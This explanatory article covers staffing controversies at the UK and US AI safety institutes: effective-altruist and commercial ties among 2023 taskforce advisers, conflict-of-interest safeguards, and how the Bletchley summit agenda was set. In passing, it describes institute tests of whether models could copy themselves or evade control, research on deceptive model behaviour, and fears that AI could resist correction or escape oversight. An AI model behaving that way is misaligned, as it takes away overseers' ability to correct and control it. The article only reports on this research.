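# Effective-altruist ties and staffing controversies at the US and UK AI safety institutes

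## What are the AI safety institutes, and what is effective altruism?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models. Both took the name AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and have since dropped it. In 2023 and 2024, critics objected that people with ties to effective altruism were advising or helping to run them. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could end humanity, and its donors have paid for much of the research on that danger.

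### What the two institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with more than 100 technical staff. It says it tests leading models before and after companies release them, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and gives away many of its testing tools, including Inspect. Its researchers study how much a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, how well a model's safeguards stop misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

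Companies also run tests of this kind. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's forerunner, argued for a public body because without a neutral third party the companies would be "marking their own homework". In the institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers added that only governments hold the sensitive knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security.

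In the same paper, DSIT wrote that the institute is "not a regulator". Its evaluations are not pass-or-fail tests, it does not declare any system "safe", and it is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. Its access to unreleased models began as a pledge that companies were not legally required to make.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main federal contact for testing. The institute signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center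 for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. The institute also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries and represents US interests against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. The British body's description of itself includes no comparable tasks.

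Like the UK institute, the US institute is not a regulator. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), drew a contrast with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. The AI institutes can run tests if the companies cooperate and publish the results if their governments allow it, but they cannot prescribe anything. Most of their influence therefore comes from what they find and whom they tell, so a limit on what their officials may say would matter more than it would at an agency with legal powers.

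### Names and budgets

The names have changed often enough to confuse anyone who reads the older documents.

| Date | Body | New name |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
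| Autumn 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

These names include the terms "frontier" and "super intelligence". GO-Science, the British government's science office, used "frontier AI" in 2023 to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. "Super intelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but the US government now uses it for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". When the US institute writes about "SI systems", it therefore means ordinary AI models, and the phrase is not evidence that its staff hold any particular belief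 about machines more intelligent than people.

The US institute has $10 million a year, which Burke put at about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million for the UK institute, roughly in line with the £66 million per financial year it reports. The UK institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its funding began with the £100 million that the government announced for the taskforce in 2023, and DSIT promised in its founding paper to maintain the 2024/25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. The funding gap is odd, given that most of the leading AI companies are American. OpenAI, whose models the US institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money.

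### Measurement and voluntary standards at NIST

The US institute is a small, new part of NIST, an old agency with established ways of working. NIST mainly does measurement. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time, runs an Office of Weights and Measures, and sells reference materials, which are samples measured so carefully that other laboratories can check their equipment against them. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's web page for its AI work, lists AI as a topic alongside fire, forensic science and neutron research.

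In this tradition, a good measurement has a clearly defined quantity, a procedure that another laboratory can repeat, and a stated uncertainty. NIST has tried to apply the same discipline to AI. It describes a consortium on AI innovation and adoption whose six task groups each cover a different aspect of "measurement science and evaluation". The US institute takes the same approach. In late 2026, NIST was seeking public comments by 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with help from AI.

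Such work produces voluntary standards, which NIST helps companies write. The agency depends on its reputation, because firms adopt its guidelines when they believe it is competent and has no cause of its own to promote. An appointee who seems to have a cause can damage that reputation without doing anything improper. Critics of a 2024 appointment to the US institute appealed to this tradition of neutrality.

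Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit poorly with NIST's habits of measurement. A statement such as "there is a one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone" does not come from a repeatable procedure and cannot be checked against a series of past cases. Those habits still allow work on extreme risks, because a laboratory can measure whether a model finds flaws in software or gives useful help to someone making a toxin. Such results are relevant to how much harm AI could do, whatever one thinks of the forecast.

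### Effective altruism and the fear of AI

Effective altruism started with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026) recounts in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the idea was to treat ethics like a mathematical problem and ask which causes save the most lives per dollar. This led the movement to favour cheap measures in poor countries, such as bednets against malaria. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, claims in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that its donors have directed $1.4 billion, through charity evaluators such as GiveWell, to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives.

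The effective altruism movement has no leader or spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports it without directing it, and anyone can adopt or drop the label. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, respondents were generally young and highly educated, and about 69 per cent were male and 70 per cent left-leaning.

Effective altruists came to AI through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists note that far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Suppose a catastrophe would prevent 100 billion future lives. Lowering its probability by one in a million would then save 100,000 lives in expectation, more than most charities could hope to save. This reasoning leads to a concern with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The calculation is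 only as reliable as its probabilities, and nobody knows how to measure those for AI, which is the same difficulty a NIST metrologist would raise.

Longtermists who worry about AI usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They fear that such systems could pursue goals that people did not intend and resist correction. Officials call this loss of control, and it was never only an EA concern. In a 2023 paper, DSIT listed it among four areas for the UK institute's early evaluations, alongside misuse, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. In the paper's foreword, the minister conceded that the existence of some AI risks was "more contentious and polarising" than that of others. People can also worry about loss of control without being longtermists, because anyone who expects AGI within a decade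 or two can fear for people already alive.

People disagree about how much of the movement shares the fear. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who joined the movement in the 2010s, argues that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. She complains that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Singer, Olvera and Robinson all have an interest in presenting the movement as broad, though critics could check Robinson's claim about money.

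### How the movement came to fund and staff AI safety

The largest funder linked to EA is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds many causes besides AI, and Olvera credits it as the first big funder of the American campaign to build more housing. It was also an early funder in AI. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA-linked groups have for years paid for research on how to keep people in control of AI systems.

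The movement supplied the field with people as well as money. Forlini describes many adherents who went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity. Many of them chose safety work. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who had at first found the movement's interest in AI "a little bit off-putting", told AFP that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. That is probably an overstatement, since computer scientists outside EA had also warned of the danger. Still, the field was small when governments began looking for experts. DSIT observed in November 2023 that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, and that most of the evaluation took place inside the top AI companies. A government hiring people with such experience in 2023 would have struggled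 to avoid EA connections altogether.

By then the connections had become an embarrassment. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been EA's most famous donor and public face. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. EA had grown steadily until that year, according to AFP, and the collapse damaged it badly. Critics could point to a man who had talked about doing the most good while he stole from his customers. The UK taskforce began work within months of the collapse, and the US institute opened a year after it. In September 2026, Trump administration officials began to attack the movement by name, which made its reputation a national political issue.

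### What a "tie" can mean

Critics who say that an official has ties to effective altruism may mean that the official holds EA views, such as the view that preventing extinction deserves priority over other causes. The evidence for this is what the person has said or written. Critics may instead mean that the official, or a former employer, took EA-linked money. Grant records can settle that, but the size and date of the grant also matter, as does whether the recipient hopes for more. Or they may mean only that the official has worked with people who hold the views or took the money. This is probably true of most people who have spent several years in AI safety, and on its own it shows very little about what any of them thinks.

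Anthropic's founders show that people can have close ties to EA without claiming the label. AFP describes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei, the president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at the company. *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Yet Scribner reports that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. Linking them to EA may be guilt by association, or they may be avoiding a label that has been damaging since 2022. The public facts are not enough to tell which.

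Fear of AI is also a poor guide to whether someone is an effective altruist. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and very few of them can have any link to the movement. An official who warns about AGI may have taken the idea from effective altruists, computer scientists or the news, and a suspicious listener often cannot tell which. Staff at both institutes have worked under that kind of suspicion since 2023, and it may have changed what they could say about AGI.

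## Who advised the UK government on AI risk in 2023, and what were their ties?

The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the British taskforce, and a board of seven advised it. One of the seven, the American AI researcher Paul Christiano, was a well-known supporter of effective altruism (EA). EA funders had also paid for research by David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped plan the taskforce's work, and by several of the taskforce's partner organisations. Most of the other advisers had no known link to the movement. Hogarth and the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had commercial ties to AI companies. Those ties raise a different problem from links to EA, though journalists often reported the two together.

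### How the taskforce began

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability and encourage the adoption of safe models. By June the emphasis had moved towards safety research. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the body on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce so that its chair could make decisions quickly.

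Hogarth had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?*, he had reportedly invested in more than 40 start-ups through Plural. In April 2023 he argued in a *Financial Times* essay, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", that AI companies were moving too fast. Ministers did not mention the essay when they appointed him two months later. Many people outside EA shared his view, and Hogarth does not appear to have called himself an effective altruist.

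*Large language models and generative AI* (2024), by the House of Lords communications and digital committee, reported that the £100 million covered two financial years. The first year's budget was £35.5 million, of which about 87 per cent was capital spending, leaving less than £5 million for salaries and administration.

Meanwhile, ministers were closing older advisory bodies. In July 2023 they disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on AI since 2019 and was tasked with promoting its adoption. On 9 September they closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, two days after the taskforce announced its own board. These closures probably left the new advisers with less competition for ministers' attention.

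### The board, the researchers and the partners

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named the board's first seven members. Three were senior national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, brought experience of how AI affects patients and doctors.

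The two AI researchers were Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and then co-founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

Clifford, the board's vice-chair, was also the prime minister's joint representative for the international AI Safety Summit, which he helped prepare and which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the government's funder of high-risk science.

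When Hogarth arrived in June, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join, was the only researcher at DSIT with experience of frontier AI. Hogarth measured progress by his team's total years of such experience, which rose from three to 50 in eleven weeks. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported 150 by the end of October. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, and Krueger helped scope the research programme before the summit. Other early recruits came from Microsoft and DeepMind, and from the AI safety groups Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety.

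In October the taskforce added Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI who had led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter. The UK government's later *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* identifies Leung as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

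Hogarth's measure favoured people from AI companies and safety non-profits, and so did his recruitment pitch. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October. That appeal works best on people who already think the danger is serious.

By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organisations. Four worked mainly on catastrophic risks or on keeping AI under control:

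- ARC Evals, then part of ARC and now called METR, had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt.
- Redwood Research studied AI safety.
- The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, agreed to help the taskforce reach the wider scientific community.
- Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour in models.

The other seven were more mixed. Trail of Bits is a cybersecurity firm, RAND is a large research non-profit, and OpenMined builds tools that give researchers controlled access to models and data. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to develop tests of AI's effects on society. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported new contracts with the remaining three: Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty.

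Some people and organisations had more than one role. Christiano advised the taskforce while ARC, which he had co-founded, worked for it. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were partners and had also supplied recruits. Hogarth wrote that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but he did not explain how the taskforce had chosen its partners. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported, in muddled wording, that board members were serving as individuals and would take no part in procurement deals involving their own organisations.

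### What the press investigations found

Politico Europe published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" on 14 September 2023, a week after the taskforce named its board. ("Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.) The article connected Sunak's turn towards AI safety with Silicon Valley and effective altruism, and it included concerns about ARC. Lists of jobs and grants cannot establish the headline's claim that these people were changing Sunak's plans without evidence of what the advisers recommended and whether ministers listened. The Lords committee later cited the article as a sign of public interest in Hogarth's views.

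In October, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published a dossier, and Byline Times published an article based on it, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The two texts make largely the same points about the same four people and come from one investigation, so neither independently confirms the other.

Their best evidence of an EA tie concerned Christiano. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI, he worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. The Citizens found this in Open Philanthropy's own disclosure of relationships, which makes it hard to dispute. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC, which had received extensive funding from EA bodies. Byline Times added that Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that had taken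 $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. As evidence of his beliefs, The Citizens linked to a list of his writings on the EA movement's online forum.

The shared home and the advisory post tied Christiano closely to EA's main funder, but any conflict of interest they created concerned a grant made six years before he advised the British government. His position at ARC is more relevant to the taskforce because ARC could gain standing from the partnership while he, its co-founder, sat on the board.

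For Krueger, The Citizens mainly cited funding. It found that Open Philanthropy had given $1.25 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $880,000, with smaller sums coming from the Long-Term Future Fund ($200,000) and the EA Foundation Fund ($10,000). Krueger had also worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity, and had helped secure a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

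The total, about $2.3 million, is large for a young academic. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" it, wording that does not appear in the dossier. The phrase may mislead, because research grants normally pay for students, staff and computing. The Citizens also called Krueger a very prominent figure in the movement but did not quote anything he had said about it. An academic who works on alignment and takes money from the field's largest funders may share their philosophy, or may just need to pay a research group.

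The complaints about Clifford and Bengio were mostly about commercial ties. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Google owns DeepMind, and The Citizens described Clifford as "deep in Google money". That goes further than its evidence, which covers investments by the two founders, not by Google. Google did fund Mila, Bengio's institute, with about $10 million in three awards from 2016 to 2022. Bengio also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020, and he stayed on as an adviser to ServiceNow, which supplies several British public bodies. His only EA link in either text is Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila.

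The Citizens concluded from these backgrounds that the influence of big technology companies and EA together explained why extinction was on the summit's agenda. It cited no minutes, emails or interviews showing what any adviser had recommended. Byline Times was more careful and wrote that the group "risks being unduly influenced by private interests". But it gave a poor account of EA, describing the movement as centred on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate more), which has little to do with why effective altruists went into AI research.

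Neither text discussed the security officials or the doctor on the board, or the partner organisation that was testing AI's effects on society, so readers would have thought the group was more uniform than it was. Neither included a reply from the four people it criticised. Byline Times asked DSIT for comment, including on whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and what the conflicts policy meant in practice, but DSIT did not respond.

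The investigation also contained little about the partners other than ARC. Open Philanthropy's public grants list includes Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND, so EA money had reached a good part of the taskforce's network.

### What the government disclosed about Hogarth

Parliament asked mainly about Hogarth's investments. When ministers appointed him in June 2023, they announced that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe, but they did not name the companies. In September Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked DSIT what it had done. Its most senior official, Sarah Munby (2023), replied in October that she had reviewed his holdings in detail and that the two of them had signed a joint statement, which she refused to publish because it was commercially sensitive. She also wrote that they "are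 putting in place" the safeguards, which ministers had promised four months earlier would apply from the start of his appointment.

A House of Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. In its February 2024 report, it found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later policy changes, and it acknowledged that he had lost money by taking the job. But it thought the public knew too little about the safeguards against conflicts of interest, so it asked the government to describe them in more detail and to confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete.

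Michelle Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, answered that everyone who joined the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest. In that part of her reply, which Computer Weekly also reported, she did not address the six-month deadline or outside advisers, who had drawn most of the press criticism.

According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology last updated in February 2025, Hogarth had held shares in four companies within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold all but the Stability AI shares, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which the department had judged out of scope.

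The sale price was fixed at the shares' June 2023 value, so Hogarth could not profit from any rise in their value after he became chair. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since then, so the rule probably cost him a great deal. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and to keep non-public information from his outside businesses.

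Hogarth kept working at Plural throughout, but agreed not to take part in its decisions on investments within the institute's scope. The chair's job was part-time, and a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* gives the commitment for his 2025 term as ten days a year.

These measures were serious and went further than most press coverage implied. However, the taskforce gave Faculty a contract in October 2023, although the department had judged the company to be outside the taskforce's scope. The department did not publish the date Hogarth sold his shares or say whether he had withdrawn from the decision to award the contract.

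The government also never explained how it treated ties to effective altruism. The code for public appointees requires them to declare any interests, including non-financial ones, that might appear to conflict with their duties. Membership of a movement with strong views on AI could arguably count. Hogarth declared no such interest, and the department's answers to Parliament dealt with money and companies.

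### EA ties and commercial ties compared

The table separates the two kinds of tie. "None reported" means that neither the press investigation nor the official documents describe one.

| Person and role in 2023 | EA tie | Commercial tie | Source | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, chair | None reported | Shares in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty; partner at Plural | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Agreed to sell or give up gains; answered questions from the Lords |
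| Matt Clifford, board vice-chair and summit representative | None reported | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which DeepMind founders backed | The Citizens | None printed |
| Paul Christiano, board member | Stated support; former adviser to Open Philanthropy; shared a home with its director; EA funding for ARC | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 | The Citizens | None printed; DSIT did not answer about OpenAI shares |
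| David Krueger, research adviser | About $2.3 million in grants; mentor for 80,000 Hours | None reported | The Citizens | None printed |
| Yoshua Bengio, board member | Open Philanthropy grant to Mila | Google funding for Mila; adviser to ServiceNow | The Citizens | None printed |
| Jade Leung, researcher from October | Not examined by The Citizens | Worked at OpenAI | Frontier AI Taskforce | Not applicable |
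| Anne Keast-Butler, Matt Collins and Alex van Someren, board members | None reported | Van Someren was formerly a venture capitalist | Frontier AI Taskforce | Not applicable |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard, board member | None reported | None reported | Frontier AI Taskforce | Not applicable |

Christiano is the only person in the table with documented support for EA as a philosophy. Five of the seven board members had no reported EA tie, and Bengio's was a grant to an institute with many other funding sources. The chair and vice-chair both had commercial ties, but neither had a reported EA tie. On this evidence, effective altruists were among the advisers, especially on the technical side, but they did not lead the board or make up most of it.

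The board's membership is also weak evidence of who had the most influence. A technical adviser could easily matter more than an intelligence chief in discussions of how to test a language model. In 2024 the AI Security Institute still listed original members Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins among its external advisers, while Christiano had moved to the US institute.

### Sunak's and Clifford's later posts at Anthropic

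Hogarth gave up his shares in Anthropic to advise the government. Two of the people he had worked with later took jobs at Anthropic. Sunak, who lost office in July 2024, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company in 2025. Former ministers had to consult a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), before taking such posts.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) noted that Sunak had been the driving force behind the summit and had launched the AI Safety Institute. He had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a round table of AI company heads in May 2023, but had never met the company one to one. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he had done in office.

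It was more worried about access. Anthropic has a strong interest in British policy, and a former prime minister knows whom to call. ACOBA therefore set several conditions:

- Sunak must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or contact it on the company's behalf.
- For the same period, he must not advise the company on government bids or contracts.
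- He must also limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister.

Sunak told ACOBA that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. The two-year limits ran from July 2024 to July 2026, with about ten months left when the committee wrote its advice. Effective altruism does not come up in the letter.

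Clifford's move caused more trouble because he still had a public job. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which funds a good deal of AI research. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She described the Anthropic post as a lobbying role.

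Clifford then resigned from ARIA. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The *Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought either account fit the facts.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July and had approved Clifford's plan to do both. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had agreed safeguards with Clifford in August, including that he would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. McDonald let him stay at ARIA until 6 November under stricter terms, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic.

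These jobs came two and three years after the taskforce began, so they are weak evidence about anyone's motives in 2023. They are also commercial ties, although Anthropic's early links to EA make it easy to treat them as part of the earlier controversy over EA ties. Onwurah had also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by recusal. McDonald replied on 18 September 2026, almost exactly three years after the Lords committee first asked about Hogarth. He did not answer the recusal question directly, but he had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process for handling conflicts.

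## Did those advisers set the agenda of the Bletchley summit?

The advisers probably shaped some details of the AI Safety Summit, but there is little evidence that they chose its subject. Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eleven days before the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce and three months before the taskforce named its board. By then the heads of the leading AI companies had talked to Sunak about existential threats, and hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a public warning about extinction. Effective altruism (EA) probably influenced the summit more through that warning, which came from a group with EA funding, than through the board.

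### From the white paper to Bletchley

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, proposed no new AI law at first and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness. In a box about risk assessment, ministers said a new central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI and biosecurity risks from AI. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, mentioned physical harm, national security and mental health, but not extinction. She also warned that heavy-handed rules could slow the adoption of AI.

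Ministers published the white paper's short line on AGI before the taskforce had a chair or a board. The government had already written in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. A researcher on a programme run partly by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge called the white paper's line encouraging and looked forward to advising the government on it. People who worried about extinction were therefore already talking to the government.

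Seven months later, in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a "superintelligence", with extinction as a possible result (Heale 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). He called this an extreme and unlikely case. The House of Lords communications and digital committee later reviewed the government's announcements and concluded that the focus had moved during 2023 from balancing innovation with risk to "a primary focus on AI safety".

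| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models |
| 29 March | Ministers publish the white paper and announce a taskforce on foundation models |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, explains that he has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers |
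| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Scientists and executives publish a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | Ministers name Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
| 4 September | The government publishes its aims for the summit |
| 7 September | The taskforce names its advisory board |
| 16 October | The government publishes the summit programme |
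| 25 October | The government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI |
| 26 October | Sunak speaks at the Royal Society |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

People often advise a government before it gives them a title, so appointment dates are an imperfect guide to when their advice began. Matt Clifford was already helping to set up the taskforce in early June, when he told TalkTV that AI could be powerful enough within two years to "kill many humans". He later complained that the headlines had misrepresented his views. Clifford is the adviser best placed to have influenced the decision to hold a summit, and neither the press nor the government has reported any tie between him and EA.

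### What else had changed by June

ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI's progress visible to people who had never read a research paper. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" by the time Sunak announced his plans. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought that Sunak had begun to warn seriously about AI only after the open letter in March, and said that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then.

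Hinton's warning carried weight because he had helped invent the technology and had just given up a job at Google. A few weeks later, more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported the number of signatories and contrasted the statement with a British government that was still "keenly light touch". A week later, Sunak stood beside President Biden in Washington and announced the summit.

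The companies also had direct access to Sunak. Downing Street's account of the 24 May meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks he discussed with the three chief executives. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). This is better evidence of influence than someone's past jobs because it identifies who spoke to the prime minister and about what, though it does not show what Hassabis advised. Shortly before the summit, he publicly defended its focus and argued that people should discuss the risks of AGI well before it is imminent, according to ITPro Today.

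Sunak had diplomatic reasons too. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said the prime minister had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7. The EU was finishing a broad AI law and the United States had most of the leading companies, so extreme risk was an area where a middle-sized country could still lead. ITPro Today also quoted observers who saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence after Brexit, attract investment and improve the image of an unpopular leader before an election. White's explanation is convenient for the government, but it is specific and fits the summit's narrow scope.

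Some of these causes had ties to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety, the EA-funded group that later became a partner of the taskforce, organised the extinction statement. According to his professional biography, David Krueger, the EA-funded academic who helped plan the taskforce's research, initiated it. If the statement influenced Sunak, then Krueger, who was one of the people in the later controversy, helped to change British policy, but he did so through a public appeal that Hinton, Hassabis and many others signed.

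### What the summit covered

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's summary as chair. The published programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had eight discussion sessions on the first day. Four dealt with risks:

- **Misuse:** how current and coming models could affect global safety, including biosecurity and cybersecurity.
- **Unpredictable advances:** sudden leaps in ability as companies build larger models, ways of forecasting them, and what they mean for open-source AI.
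- **Loss of control:** whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight, and how to monitor and prevent this.
- **Integration into society:** election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

In the other four, delegates discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Topics included thresholds for dangerous abilities, licensing and areas for joint research. The day ended with a panel on AI in education. On the second day Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. Delegates also discussed priorities for the years to 2028 in a session chaired by the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023).

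Loss of control therefore took up one session in eight, as did the social harms that critics accused the organisers of ignoring. The label "frontier" still narrowed the discussion. A crude algorithm that a benefits office uses to flag fraud can ruin someone's life, but it is nowhere near the frontier and so did not fit the programme.

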